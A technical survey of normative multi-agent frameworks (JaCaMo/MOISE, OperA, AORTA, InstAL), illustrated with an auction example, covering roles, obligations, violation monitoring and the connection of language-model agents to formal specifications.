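The name JaCaMo combines Jason, CArtAgO and MOISE, three platforms that existed before it. Jason is for programming the agents. Each agent has beliefs, goals and a library of plans, and each plan consists of a trigger, a context that must hold, and a body of actions. A buyer's plan for settling a debt might look like this:

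`+!pay : owes(P) & credit(C) & C >= P <- transfer(P).`

When the goal "pay" arises, the buyer transfers P if it believes that it owes P and has enough credit. JaCaMo's designers assumed that a programmer would write such plans by hand, but researchers have since put language models inside Jason agents.

CArtAgO is used to program the environment, which consists of artifacts. An artifact is a shared tool or resource with operations agents can perform, properties they can observe, and signals it sends out. A course at Mines Saint-Étienne uses artifacts to run auctions. The owner of a future house creates one auction artifact for each building task, companies bid through its "bid" operation, and the winners adopt roles in a MOISE organisation that coordinates the building. This division of labour also suits the running example, because MOISE cannot express the rule that each bid must exceed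 the last by 5 euros, but a programmer can write that check into the artifact's "bid" operation. Boissier and colleagues note that moving such decisions from agents to artifacts limits the agents' autonomy, which may be useful when outsiders could be malicious.

JaCaMo runs the organisation through artifacts too. The Moise documentation describes two main kinds, a GroupBoard for each group and a SchemeBoard for each running scheme. Agents adopt roles and commit to missions by performing operations on these boards. Agents that observe the boards form beliefs from what they display, including who plays which role, who has committed to what, how far each goal has progressed, and which obligations are active. The boards also send a signal when an obligation arises, is fulfilled, goes unfulfilled or becomes inactive. All participants therefore have access to a shared record of obligations, which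 a set of role prompts lacks.

Earlier MOISE software used a central manager instead of artifacts. In *Organisation Oriented Programming with Moise+ at the system and agent levels*, Hübner (2009) objected that such infrastructure had too much power, because it made decisions about violations that agents could not inspect or influence. *Orwell's Nightmare for Agents?* made nearly the opposite complaint, that the central version could not detect unfulfilled obligations and had no sanctions. In the artifact-based design, the boards detect violations and agents decide what to do about them.

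The layers connect by name, which creates a practical difficulty. If a norm obliges an agent to achieve a goal called g34, the agent needs a plan for a goal with that name. Boissier and colleagues mention shared vocabularies and learning agents as ways around this. A language model might cope better than a hand-written agent, since it could read a description such as "pay the auction house 60 euros", but relying on such descriptions brings back the problem of interpretation that formal goals were meant to avoid.

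### What JaCaMo refuses and what it only asks for

Boissier and colleagues write that agent behaviour "is not regimented" in their approach. Hübner's rules do regiment some things, however. By default, the software refuses an agent's attempt to

- adopt a role that is full, or incompatible with a role it already holds;
- commit to a mission that is full, or that no norm gives to its role;
- abandon a mission before achieving its goals;
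- report a goal as achieved before the goal is enabled, or without having committed to it.

These are all changes to the organisation's records. Everything else is a duty, which an agent can ignore. In one of MOISE's demonstration programs, two writers, Alice and Carol, each have duties to help with a paper's text and its bibliography. Alice accepts both. Carol has one plan that commits her to the text and another that prints a message saying she is ignoring any other obligation. JaCaMo supplies an optional library of plans that make an agent adopt every goal the organisation gives it.

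A designer can replace a refusal with a duty for somebody to deal with the problem. For instance, the auction house could let a fourth buyer in and oblige the auctioneer to take on a mission for sorting out the overcrowding. Hübner's list of conditions with refusal as the default also includes missing a goal's deadline, which is odd because software can't stop time from passing. A duty is the only consequence that makes sense for that entry.

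The auction's rule about unpaid lots falls between the two categories. The auctioneer can't report "next" as achieved while "pay" is outstanding, but MOISE doesn't stop it from telling the buyers that lot 2 is open at 40 euros. JaCaMo has no equivalent of the governor, through which every message must pass. The older central software came closer, since agents had to send their messages through a component called the OrgBox. The communication links in the structural part don't prevent the message either, because Hübner's translation produces no rules from them.

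Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, partly fill this gap with runtime verification, which means checking a system's behaviour against a formal property while it runs. Their software copies every message between JaCaMo agents to an outside monitor. If a message violates a property, the monitor's response reaches a special agent, which can warn the agents involved. They tried it on a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds through a chatbot, and wrote two properties for it. One property forbids staff to change the subject after asking for a check of an allocation, until they have replied to the result. The other says that a question must get an answer before anything else happens:

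{let ag1, ag2; question(ag1, ag2) answer(ag2, ag1)}*

The star means the pattern can repeat any number of times. A similar pattern could require a payment from b after every sale to b and before the next offer. The monitor detects violations but doesn't block them, so it would flag an early opening of lot 2 only after the buyers had heard about it. Read literally, the property above would also flag two unrelated conversations that overlap, since any message other than the expected answer counts as a violation. Engelmann and colleagues report one case study and no measurements, so we don't know how often such false alarms occur.

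### Early evidence from a game and a contest

Jensen tested whether an explicit organisation is worth the effort by programming the same strategy twice for a team version of the game Bomberman, in which two teams try to blow each other up in a maze. One team used ordinary Jason agents, while the other used Jason with MOISE+, so that its agents received their goals from a scheme. He compared the two on code structure, development speed, performance, debugging and several other points.

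The plain Jason team did better, with agents that reacted faster, adapted more easily to changes and were more robust. The MOISE+ agents lost time between goals because each had to report success to a special agent and wait to hear what came next. An agent exploring the map was worst off, because finishing an exploration ended the scheme and somebody had to create a new one before the agent could continue. When MOISE+ refused an agent a role, it gave no reason the agent could use, and agents could not check beforehand whether they would be accepted. But Jensen found that writing the organisation first forced him to think about what the agents were for, and that he no longer had to program the transitions between goals.

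He concluded that organisations are worthwhile when a system has many agents and a complicated structure, such as one for reviewing conference papers. This is plausible, but it is one programmer's judgement from one game, without published scores. Part of the disadvantage came from the communication overhead of the central software, so that part may not carry over to JaCaMo.

The 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest was in some ways a better test, because teams chose their tools in order to win. Two teams of ten agents competed on a grid to assemble structures out of blocks, and each agent had about four seconds to choose each action. Cardoso, Ferrando and Papacchini (2020), in *LFC*, describe their winning entry, built on JaCaMo. They used Jason for the agents and CArtAgO for the connection to the game and for shared data such as maps. They did not use MOISE, because they ran out of time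 and gave other features priority. Instead, each agent kept a belief about its current role. They list the features they went without, including groups, role hierarchies and the coordination of plans, and say they hoped to use MOISE in a later contest.

So a team that knew JaCaMo well found it could win a contest without an organisation, using about as many agents as Jensen thought would justify one. I think this is only weak evidence against using MOISE in an auction house. The main reason to keep the rules outside the agents is that different people build the agents, whereas the contest team wrote all ten itself and could trust them.

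### MOISE roles for learned policies

Programmers can read a Jason agent's plans, which makes the agent easy to govern in that respect. Soulé, Jamont and colleagues applied MOISE+ to agents whose behaviour no one had programmed.

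## How does OperA separate the organisation's aims from the agents' own?

OperA puts the organisation's aims and the agents' own aims in separate parts of the specification and connects them with contracts. In an auction, for example, the house wants its lots sold and paid for, while a buyer wants a cheap painting or wants to keep a rival from getting it. Agents in OperA can settle some of the contract terms themselves, whereas an agent that commits to a mission in MOISE takes it as the designer wrote it.

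Dignum, Meyer and colleagues (2002) set out the framework, not yet called OperA, in *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies*, and Virginia Dignum developed it in her thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004). The 2002 paper calls the orderly society in the specification fictive because the designer does not build the agents that will join it. Those agents have their own goals, so their behaviour will differ somewhat from the specification.

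### Three nested models

OperA therefore describes the intended society, its actual members and their actual agreements separately:

- organisational model: `OM = (R, CF, I, N)`
- social model: `SM = (OM, A, M)`
- interaction model: `IM = (SM, IC)`

In the organisational model, R is the set of roles, each with goals, norms and interaction rules. CF is the shared vocabulary and message types, I is the set of scenes and the order in which they can occur, and N is the set of norms. The model has no separate entry for the owners' overall aim, because the designer divides it among the roles' goals. Some roles, such as buyer and seller, pursue the society's business. Others, such as a registrar who records the participants, keep the society running. Roles can exclude one another, as in an electronic institution, and one role can turn into another, as when a buyer becomes a preferred client.

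The social model adds a set of agents, A, and a set of social contracts, M. A social contract, which Dignum and colleagues compare to an employment contract, states which roles an agent will play, under which rules and conditions, for how long and with what sanctions. In the auction, buyer 1's contract might set a credit limit of 100 euros and a 10-euro fine for late payment, while buyer 2, a long-standing customer, might have until the evening to pay. The same organisational model can therefore be used with many different sets of agents.

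The interaction model adds IC, the interaction contracts, in which agents agree with one another how to carry out a scene.

### Fixing the payment but not the messages

The organisational model describes each scene in a script, which lists the participating roles, the vocabulary and the landmarks. A landmark is a set of statements that must be true at some point in the interaction, such as "buyer 1 has paid for lot 1". For settling a sale, the landmarks might be

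sold(lot 1, buyer 1, 60) ≤ paid(lot 1, 60) ≤ opened(lot 2)

where ≤ means "comes before". A norm adds the duty. The trading society in the 2002 paper has almost exactly the rule the auction needs:

OBL(buyer, pay-goods(Prod, Price, Seller), settle-trade)

The last term is the name of the scene, so the norm applies to the buyer in that scene, who is the winner of the auction.

Buyer 1 can now make one transfer of 60 euros, pay 20 and then 40, or ask whether a friend can pay. The script allows any of these, as long as the debt is settled before lot 2 opens. An electronic institution would need a separate path for each, with a message template on every move. Dignum and colleagues say that electronic institutions inspired their way of drawing scenes, with the important difference that their landmarks set boundaries for an interaction without completely fixing it.

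The designer decides how much choice to leave the agents, since each extra landmark removes some of it. A script with a landmark after every bid would closely resemble the message graph of the earlier auction scene. That may be right for a fast falling-price auction, because the buyers have no time to discuss procedure.

The agents fill the gaps with an interaction contract. In the 2002 paper's example, a seller and a buyer have agreed on a bicycle for 500 euros, and the landmarks require only that the buyer pay. Their contract has four clauses:

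1. The seller must hand over the bicycle within two days.
2. The buyer must then pay within one day.
3. If the seller is late, the sale is off.
4. If the buyer is late, the price rises by 10 euros.

This contract suits parties who trust each other. Parties who don't could satisfy the same script by handing the bicycle and the money to a third party, who passes them on once both have arrived.

The contracts are based on a logic that can describe broken duties. O_a φ means that agent a has an obligation to bring about φ, and viol(a, φ) marks a state in which a has failed to do so. A sanction is a further obligation whose fulfilment removes the violation, so a late buyer who pays 510 euros is no longer in violation. If the buyer doesn't pay the 510 either, the contract has no clause for what happens next. The 2002 paper allows such gaps because contracts need not cover everything. It leaves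 these cases to the norms of the society, under which the buyer might be expelled.

The freedom has a price, because somebody has to find out whether "buyer 1 has paid" is true. OperA gives this work to roles.

### A market for knowledge

The first main application illustrates those roles. Dignum, Dignum and Meyer (2004), in *An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations*, describe a large Dutch insurance company whose experts on non-life insurance were spread over many business units. The company built them a shared repository and held quarterly workshops. A survey after about a year found that the experts valued the meetings but hardly used the repository. They preferred to share knowledge within a trusted group, on terms they could negotiate each time. Typically, one expert would provide a market survey in exchange for a copy of the report that would draw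 on it.

In the prototype that followed, the Knowledge Market, agents act for the people who seek knowledge and the people who own it. A gatekeeper admits members, a matchmaker finds partners, a notary registers agreements, and a monitor watches the deadlines. When someone asks for a partner, the landmarks require the matchmaker to pass the request on by one deadline, the owners to answer by a second, and the seeker to have a list of willing partners by a third. The agents decide how many messages to send in between and how to word them. One table in the specification gives the notary the job of imposing sanctions, but a norm elsewhere obliges the monitor to do it.

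The survey explains why the designers wanted negotiable terms, but it concerned the repository, so it is not evidence that OperA worked better.

### What taking part requires

An agent in an electronic institution needs to do little more than send well-formed messages. OperA requires more, because an agent can't sensibly accept a social contract it doesn't understand. Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen (2017) point out in *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents* that sanctions also depend on understanding, since an agent that doesn't know why it is being fined has no reason to change its behaviour. They call agents that can reason about such matters organisation-aware, and divide participation in an organisation into entering, playing a role and leaving.

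Before joining an organisation, an agent has to work out the benefits and drawbacks of a role. Under one test in the literature, a role is compatible with an agent if all the role's objectives are among the agent's own goals and the agent's plans can achieve them. A weaker test requires only that the role's objectives don't conflict with the agent's goals. An agent can also consider who would have power over it once it joins.

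An agent playing the role has to decide which objectives to pursue itself, which to delegate, and whether to follow a norm that conflicts with its own goals. Some designs fix the agent's priorities, so that it always puts obligations before desires. Others weigh the value of the forbidden outcome against what the agent would lose by violating the norm. Buyer 1, with 60 euros left and a second auction about to start, might find a 10-euro fine worth paying.

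An agent can also do harm by leaving a role. In Jensen and colleagues' example of an auction house, a buyer should generally not be able to give up the role before paying, or at least not without a sanction.

### AORTA's rules

Their own contribution, AORTA, is a component that adds this reasoning to an existing agent with beliefs and goals, without rebuilding the agent. It stores the organisation as simple facts, such as which agent plays which role and which role depends on which other for an objective. Obligations have the form

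O(p < δ | c)

which means that once c holds, the agent must bring about p before δ holds. If δ comes first, the obligation is violated.

OperA's landmarks translate into this form. A landmark becomes the thing to achieve, the one before it becomes the condition, and the one after it becomes the deadline. For the winner of lot 1 this gives

O(paid(lot 1) < opened(lot 2) | sold(lot 1))

If the auctioneer opens lot 2 too early, buyer 1 is in breach, and if the auctioneer waits, buyer 1 can wait for ever. Jensen and colleagues warn that a final landmark gets no deadline and that the designer may have to add one by hand. The auction needs a time limit here too, such as ten minutes after the sale.

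AORTA runs in a cycle. It reads new messages and changes in the environment, and then applies three sets of rules:

- Obligation rules record which duties have become active, been fulfilled or been violated.
- Option rules list what the agent could do about the organisation: take on a role, give one up, pursue an objective, delegate it, or tell another agent that it is done.
- Action rules, written by the programmer, choose at most one of the options.

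An action rule has the form "option : context → action". For example,

role(evaluator) : goal(evaluated(Bid, Result)) → enact(evaluator)

makes an agent take the role of evaluator if the role is open to it and it already wants to evaluate a bid.

The option rules deliberately let an agent consider a role if it can achieve at least one of the role's main objectives, so an agent that can bid but cannot pay would get the option of becoming a buyer. The rules suggest giving up a role only when all its main objectives are complete. If "paid" were an objective of every buyer, a buyer who won nothing would never get the suggestion to leave. The designer would do better to put the debt in a separate winner role, as in the MOISE version. Nothing forces an agent to follow these suggestions, though, and its own plans can still lead it to leave.

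### A late bid for a bridge

Jensen and colleagues illustrate the rules with a tender for building a bridge. Dave is the contractor. Alice, Bob and Charlie are bidders, and the lowest price wins. Eve could be a bidder or an evaluator, and chooses to be an evaluator because she wants to find the best tender. Bids are due by time 5 and evaluations by time 10.

1. The tender is public, so the obligation rules give each bidder a duty to submit before time 5. All five agents record all three duties.
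2. Each bidder gets the option of pursuing that objective, and an action rule turns it into a goal.
3. By time 4, Bob has bid 10 and Charlie 12. Dave's role depends on these bids, so an option rule suggests telling him, and they do.
4. At time 5, Alice has not bid. The agents record a violation against her.
5. Alice then bids 6, and Dave forwards all three bids to Eve.
6. Eve's action rule commits her to checking a bid only if its bidder has no recorded violation. She passes over Alice, evaluates the other two and tells Dave that Bob has won.

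The cheapest bid lost because it was late, and no central authority had to reject it. Eve could have evaluated it anyway if that had suited her, but Dave could then have ignored her choice because he had his own record of the violation.

This is a derivation on paper, not a measured experiment, and its agents do whatever their roles require. Jensen and colleagues had connected an earlier version of AORTA to Jason, the agent language in JaCaMo. They leave it to future work to prove that the operating rules match their formal definition of an obligation.

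Each agent also keeps its own record of the organisation, and it records a violation if a deadline passes and it doesn't believe the duty has been met. In the trace, Eve hears of Bob's and Charlie's bids only after time 5. Applied strictly, the rule would make her record both as late, and since no rule deletes violations, she would have nobody left to evaluate. The outcome in the paper requires Dave to forward the bids that were on time before the deadline passes. Jensen and colleagues accept that agents may hold wrong beliefs about the organisation, and consider this realistic. They also plan to connect AORTA to shared organisational artifacts like JaCaMo's boards, which would give every agent the same facts.

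### Which of this could a language model do from text?

AORTA's agents are hand-built and Jensen and colleagues tested no language models, so the following division is inference from how the rules work.

| Ability | What a model could do from text | What needs a record outside the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the specification | Read roles, norms and contracts, even in plain language | Which version is in force |
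| Decide whether to enter | Compare the role with its user's instructions | Which tools and how much money it has |
| Agree on terms | Negotiate and draft a contract | The signed terms |
| Weigh a duty against a goal | Compare the fine with the gain, and give reasons | The amount and the deadline |
| Know what it owes | Recall what the conversation contains | Active, fulfilled and violated duties, and the time |
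| Leave | Ask to leave and explain why | Whether any debt remains |

A language model would probably help most with the first row. AORTA assumes that an agent shares the organisation's vocabulary. A model that can match differently worded goals, as it might with MOISE's goal names, could save a programmer from doing it.

An agent cannot always tell what it owes from its own conversation. Events that never appear there, such as a payment by a friend, can change a duty, and a deadline passes whether or not anyone sends a message. Eve's case shows that an agent that applies the rules correctly still reaches the wrong answer if the facts arrive late, so a more capable model would not solve this.

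An ordinary program could therefore run AORTA's obligation and option rules on a shared record and give the model a short list of options with the relevant deadlines and fines. The model would replace the action rules by choosing from this list. It could still break a norm, but a program could check that its choice was on the list and record what followed.

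## How does InstAL work out what is permitted, owed or violated?

InstAL, the Institutional Action Language, computes the state of an institution from the events that have happened in it. In OperA, an agent has to find out whether "buyer 1 has paid" is true, whereas an InstAL specification contains rules that determine which events make it true and what follows from it. Owen Cliffe gave the first full description of the language in a 2007 dissertation, and a group at the University of Bath has developed it since. Li's *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions* (2014) restates Cliffe's model as follows.

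### Events, fluents and the next state

An institution has five parts:

`I = ⟨E, F, G, C, Δ⟩`

- E is the set of events. Observed events happen outside the institution, such as a buyer raising a hand. Institutional events exist only within it, such as a bid. Some institutional events are violations.
- F is the set of fluents, which are facts that can change over time. A fluent is true while it is in the institution's current state and false when it is absent.
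- G contains the generation rules, which give the conditions under which one event counts as another.
- C contains the consequence rules, which give the fluents that an event starts or ends.
- Δ is the initial state.

Some fluents describe the domain, such as who leads the bidding. The others are normative, and they come in three types:

- **pow(e)** means that the institutional event e can take effect. Without it, e does not occur, whatever anyone does outside.
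- **perm(e)** means that e can occur without a violation. Without it, e still occurs, but so does a violation event, viol(e).
- **obl(e, d, v)** means that e must occur before the deadline event d. If d comes first, the violation event v occurs. The obligation ends in either case.

Basic InstAL has no separate fluent for prohibition, because any event without permission counts as prohibited. If a designer forgets to grant permission for an event, they forbid it by accident.

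Each observed event moves the institution from a state S to a new state. The computation goes like this:

1. Start with the observed event.
2. Add every event that the generation rules produce from it, if their conditions hold in S. Institutional actions also need their power, but violations do not.
3. Add a violation for every event that lacks permission, and for every obligation whose deadline has just occurred.
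4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears.
5. Apply the consequence rules to all these events, and remove any obligation that has been fulfilled or violated.

The new state is then (S \ ended) ∪ started, which contains every fluent in S that did not end, plus those that started.

### The auction as a specification

The following InstAL specification of the auction leaves out prices to keep it short, so the program that reports bids has to report only those that raise the price.

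```
institution auction;
type Agent;
type Lot;

exogenous event open(Lot);
exogenous event bid(Agent, Lot);
exogenous event hammer(Lot);
exogenous event pay(Agent, Lot);
exogenous event timeUp(Lot);

inst event intOpen(Lot);
inst event intBid(Agent, Lot);
inst event intSell(Agent, Lot);
inst event intPay(Agent, Lot);
violation event latePayment(Agent, Lot);

fluent leading(Agent, Lot);
fluent owns(Agent, Lot);
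fluent next(Lot, Lot);
obligation fluent obl(intPay(Agent, Lot), timeUp(Lot),
                      latePayment(Agent, Lot));

open(L) generates intOpen(L);
bid(A, L) generates intBid(A, L);
hammer(L) generates intSell(A, L) if leading(A, L);
pay(A, L) generates intPay(A, L);

intOpen(L) initiates pow(intBid(A, L));
intOpen(L) terminates pow(intOpen(L));

intBid(A, L) initiates leading(A, L);
intBid(A, L) terminates leading(B, L);

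intSell(A, L) initiates pow(intPay(A, L)),
    obl(intPay(A, L), timeUp(L), latePayment(A, L));
intSell(A, L) terminates leading(A, L), pow(intBid(B, L));

intPay(A, L) initiates owns(A, L);
intPay(A, L) initiates pow(intOpen(M)) if next(L, M);
intPay(A, L) terminates pow(intPay(A, L));

latePayment(A, L) initiates pow(intOpen(M)) if next(L, M);
latePayment(A, L) terminates pow(intPay(A, L)), perm(bid(A, M));

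initially pow(intOpen(lot1)), pow(intSell(A, L)), next(lot1, lot2);
initially perm(bid(A, L));   % and likewise for every other event
```

The word "exogenous" marks the observed events. A separate file lists the three buyers and the two lots, and a variable such as A stands for any buyer. If a rule both starts and ends the same fluent, the fluent holds, so a buyer who bids twice in a row stays in the lead.

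InstAL has no built-in roles or groups. In the tendering example in *InstAL* (Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, 2016), a role is an ordinary fluent, such as roleOf(alice, bidder), that appears in the conditions of rules. Padget and colleagues warn that updating an agent's powers and permissions whenever it changes role becomes cumbersome without extra mechanisms. A variant called ESI adds explicit roles, scenes and landmarks, partly borrowed from OperA.

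### One sale with payment and one without

The table shows one sale, worked out by hand. It leaves out the fluents that hold from the start and don't change: next(lot1, lot2), the powers to sell and, up to the fourth event, all the permissions.

| Observed event | Institutional events | Fluents afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | pow(intOpen(lot1)) |
| 1. open(lot1) | intOpen(lot1) | pow(intBid(…, lot1)) for each of the three buyers |
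| 2. bid(buyer2, lot1) | intBid(buyer2, lot1) | the three powers to bid; leading(buyer2, lot1) |
| 3. bid(buyer1, lot1) | intBid(buyer1, lot1) | the three powers to bid; leading(buyer1, lot1) |
| 4. hammer(lot1) | intSell(buyer1, lot1) | pow(intPay(buyer1, lot1)); obl(intPay(buyer1, lot1), timeUp(lot1), latePayment(buyer1, lot1)) |
| 5a. pay(buyer1, lot1) | intPay(buyer1, lot1) | owns(buyer1, lot1); pow(intOpen(lot2)) |
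| 5b. timeUp(lot1) instead | latePayment(buyer1, lot1) | pow(intOpen(lot2)); buyer 1 no longer has permission to bid on any lot |

After the fourth event, buyer 1 has a duty to pay and the auctioneer has no power to open lot 2. An attempt to open it would have no effect. InstAL has no governor to stop the auctioneer's announcement, so the buyers might still hear it, but no bid on lot 2 would count.

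A late offer from buyer 3 for lot 1 would also have no effect, because the powers to bid ended with the sale. It would not be a violation either, since buyer 3 still has permission.

In the second version of the story, opening lot 2 still gives buyer 1 the power to bid, but not permission. A bid from buyer 1 would therefore take the lead and produce viol(bid(buyer1, lot2)).

### The translation into a logic program

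InstAL translates a specification into answer set programming so that people don't have to work out many such tables by hand. In this style of logic programming, the programmer describes what a solution looks like and a program called a solver finds all the solutions. Each solution is called an answer set, and here each one is a possible history of the institution.

The rules have the form "head :- body", where the head is true if everything in the body is. The word "not" means that the program can't derive something. Leaving out some bookkeeping, these four rules do most of the work:

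```
occurred(intBid(A,L), I) :- occurred(bid(A,L), I),
                            holdsat(pow(intBid(A,L)), I).
initiated(owns(A,L), I)  :- occurred(intPay(A,L), I).
occurred(viol(E), I)     :- occurred(E, I), not holdsat(perm(E), I).
holdsat(P, J)            :- holdsat(P, I), not terminated(P, I), next(I, J).
```

I and J are successive moments. The first two rules come from the auction specification, and the last two are the same for every institution. The fourth rule carries fluents over from one moment to the next. Without it, a programmer would need rules for everything an event leaves unchanged, such as a rule that a bid on lot 2 doesn't change who owns lot 1.

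Another rule lets the solver choose any one observed event at each moment. With three buyers and two lots, the auction has 18 possible observed events, so there are 18⁵ histories of five events, or almost 1.9 million. Padget and colleagues acknowledge that the number grows exponentially in the worst case. Designers keep it manageable by limiting the number of steps and adding constraints that discard uninteresting histories.

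### Checking a design, monitoring a run and asking what if

The Bath group originally built InstAL to check designs. The designer describes a suspicious kind of history, and the solver looks for examples. For the auction, one could ask for histories in which someone pays for a lot but doesn't own it at the end:

```
paidForNothing :- observed(pay(A,L), I), final(F),
                  not holdsat(owns(A,L), F).
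:- not paidForNothing.
```

The last line discards every history without such a case. One remaining history is open(lot1), bid(buyer1, lot1), hammer(lot1), timeUp(lot1), pay(buyer1, lot1). Buyer 1 has paid just after the deadline, when the power to pay has ended, so the money has gone and the institution records neither a purchase nor a refund due. A designer could fix this gap in the specification by adding a duty to refund late payments.

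De Vos, Padget and Satoh (2011), in *Legal Modelling and Reasoning using Institutions*, modelled a case under Japanese contract law. A buyer pays a million yen for a piece of jewellery, but the seller doesn't deliver. The buyer demands delivery within two weeks, receives nothing, and cancels the contract the day after the deadline. In the model, the buyer gets the power and the permission to cancel when the seller violates the contract and the buyer has already paid. The trace contains a cancellation and no violation by the buyer, so the cancellation is valid.

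The answer is right for this case, but the rules are looser than the law they model. Article 541 of the Civil Code, which De Vos and colleagues quote, lets a party cancel after demanding performance and waiting a reasonable period. In their trace, the power to cancel appears as soon as the seller misses the first deadline, before the buyer sends a reminder. They mention that users can query such a model for legal loopholes. A query for cancellations without a reminder would have found this one.

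InstAL can also monitor a running system. A program called the institution manager passes it one observed event at a time, and the solver returns the only possible answer, the next state. The manager extracts any new obligations and sends them to the agents. InstAL does not enforce compliance, and Padget and colleagues stress that dealing with violations is up to the participants.

Agents can also ask questions before they act. Buyer 1 could ask whether a bid on lot 2 would be a violation, or which actions would lead to owning it without a violation. Monitoring and answering questions use the same logic program as the design check, with different inputs.

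### Linked institutions

An auction usually involves other institutions, such as a bank. InstAL connects institutions through a bridge, which is itself an institution whose rules run between the others. In the tendering example of Padget and colleagues, publication, review, decision and notification are four institutions. When the deadline for bids passes in the publication institution, a rule with the keyword "xgenerates" produces the event that starts the review in the review institution. Other bridge rules start or end fluents across institutions. Each institution needs an explicit power to affect another in these ways.

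In the auction, a bridge could turn a completed transfer in the bank's institution into the event pay(buyer1, lot1). A buyer could then no longer settle a debt just by announcing a payment, but the auction would rely on the bank to report its transfers correctly.

Institutions can affect the same agents without any bridge, and their norms can then conflict. In Li's example, a castle obliges every male over sixteen to serve in the army, and a lord exempts any only son. Tom is an only son. When the lord announces the exemption, the lord's rules end both Tom's obligation to serve and his permission to do so. Because InstAL treats missing permission as prohibition, the castle's rules now require Tom to serve and the lord's rules forbid it. If the lord had ended only the obligation, Tom could have served without violating either set of rules. Some conflicts may therefore come from how somebody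 encoded a rule, and the people who wrote the original rule might not recognise them.

Li's method uses the solver to find conflicts, which are histories in which one institution permits or obliges something that another prohibits. It repairs them with inductive logic programming, which learns rules from examples. Here the conflicting histories are examples of what must not happen, and the program searches for the smallest change to a chosen institution's norms that rules them out. *Governing Governance* describes the same technique as a companion to InstAL. The smallest change is probably a good default because it preserves most of what the designer wrote, but it may not be the fairest. Somebody also has to choose which institution's norms to change, the castle's or the lord's.

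### Rules about rules

*A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions* (King, Li and colleagues, 2015) extends InstAL to tiers of institutions, in which the upper institution's norms govern which norms the lower one may impose. One of its examples is EU directives, which regulate national legislation. Unlike the original InstAL, this version permits anything that isn't prohibited.

Their worked case is a contract for photographs of storm damage. A customer can ask a service provider for a photo or for the provider's location, and the contract then obliges the provider to supply it before leaving the area. The provider has a policy about acceptable contracts. Under the policy, a contract may oblige the provider to take a photo only after the provider has accepted the request, and it may not oblige the provider to reveal a sensitive location. The second of these, in condensed notation,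 is

pro(obl(provide_location, leave), leave)

which prohibits the obligation to reveal the location until the provider leaves.

King and colleagues ran the model on a sequence of three events in which the customer requests a photo, the provider moves to a sensitive street, and the customer asks for the provider's location. The contract violates the policy twice, and the provider causes neither violation. The contract imposes the duty to take the photo before the provider has accepted, and then the duty to reveal the sensitive location. The repair program proposed several revisions. In the two that King and colleagues present, the duty to supply a photo starts when the provider accepts, and the duty to reveal a location applies only if the location isn't sensitive. Both make sense, but the program derived them from this one sequence. A full check would cover every sequence up to a chosen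 length.

A city council could use the same arrangement to regulate auction houses. For example, it might prohibit rules that fine a buyer who has not received an invoice, then check each house's specification before granting a licence.

### Choosing a fine with J-InstAL

A design check can show that a late buyer will incur a violation, but not how many buyers will pay late, which depends on the buyers and the fine. In *I-ABM*, Balke, De Vos and Padget (2013) built a prototype, J-InstAL, that connects InstAL to simulated agents written in Jason. Its institutional monitor translates the agents' acts into InstAL events, stores the current state and answers the agents' queries about it.

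In their experiment, 100 agents traded for 500 rounds. In each round, the program paired agents at random as buyer and seller, and the seller named a price between 50 and 140. Each agent could have one contract as a buyer and one as a seller. The agents honoured a contract automatically after five rounds, unless one side broke it for a better offer.

Under the InstAL rules, entering a contract ends the permission to enter another, so a second contract is valid but produces a violation. At the end of each round, the monitor fined a random selection of the violators, up to a fixed maximum that represented the capacity of the police or courts. Balke and colleagues tried eight levels of fine, from 10 to 200, and seven maximums, from 1 to 20 punishments per round. They ran each of the 56 combinations 50 times.

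- A fine of 10 did not reduce cheating, however many violators the monitor punished, because it was no larger than what an agent gained by cheating.
- A fine of 25 visibly reduced cheating when the monitor could punish eight violators per round.
- With fines of 150 or 200, cheating almost disappeared in the long run if the monitor could punish at least three violators per round.
- With only one or two punishments per round, even large fines did little, since most cheats got away with it and the agents learned this.

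The practical lesson was that an auction house could save on enforcement by heavily punishing three violators instead of eight, but that going lower would be risky. The auction's 10-euro fine looks weak by this standard. If buyer 1 finds a similar painting elsewhere for 45 euros, walking away from a 60-euro debt saves 15 euros, which is more than the fine.

Agents that did not ask the monitor which rules applied to them cheated more, possibly because they didn't know they were breaking a rule. This is evidence that a correct specification isn't enough if agents never consult it. Balke and colleagues programmed the agents to weigh past gains, past fines and the profit on offer by a fixed procedure, and the other results depend heavily on that choice. The experiment shows how to search for a suitable fine, but the numbers wouldn't carry over to people or to language-model agents. Balke and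 colleagues also point out that a single monitor could become a bottleneck, and that the whole system would fail if the monitor did.

### Norm reasoning as a service

The monitor in J-InstAL served one simulation. *Deontic Sensors* (Padget, De Vos and Page, 2018) generalises the idea by proposing that reasoning about norms be published as a separate service. It observes that existing agent platforms either can't reason about norms or build that reasoning in so tightly that other programs can't use it. A deontic sensor would report what is permitted, owed or violated to any program that reads it, as a thermometer reports the temperature. In a 2019 talk, Padget placed the sensor between the actors, human or software, and the institution's social facts. The sensor takes in the actors' actions and reports what they mean under the rules.

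An outside body could certify such a service once, many systems could reuse it, and people without training in logic could consult it. The agents don't need to share a programming language or understand the specification. The InstAL project page has command-line tools for setting up these services.

This all assumes that the service receives the right events. In J-InstAL, the agents announce in a fixed format who is buying and who is selling, and the monitor turns this into an event such as setUpContract(agent2, agent1, round1). Agents that write ordinary sentences don't use a fixed format. If buyer 1 writes "the money is on its way", some person or program has to decide whether to report pay(buyer1, lot1). Reporting that event ends the debt and makes buyer 1 the owner of the lot, even if no money ever arrives.

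A misnamed event can do as much damage. Li's model discards any event that an institution doesn't recognise, so that several institutions can share one stream of events. If a program reported buyer 1's transfer as payment(buyer1, lot1), the auction would ignore it and later record that buyer 1 had defaulted despite having paid.

Deadlines are also events, and De Vos and colleagues have a timekeeper agent report them. If no one reports timeUp(lot1), buyer 1 can owe the 60 euros forever without a violation. Cliffe and colleagues proved that the logic program computes exactly what the formal model defines for a given sequence of events, but the proof doesn't cover whether every event gets reported.

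## How are language-model agents connected to a specification, and which platforms have been tried?

A specification works on typed messages, reports of achieved goals or named events, while a language model produces text. Designers can connect the two by writing the rules into the model's prompt, by putting a program between the model and the institution to pass on only valid messages, by making the model a component of an agent that a programmer wrote, or by letting the model act while a monitor watches. The choice matters most when an agent breaks a rule. Suppose that buyer 1 in the auction is now a language-model agent.

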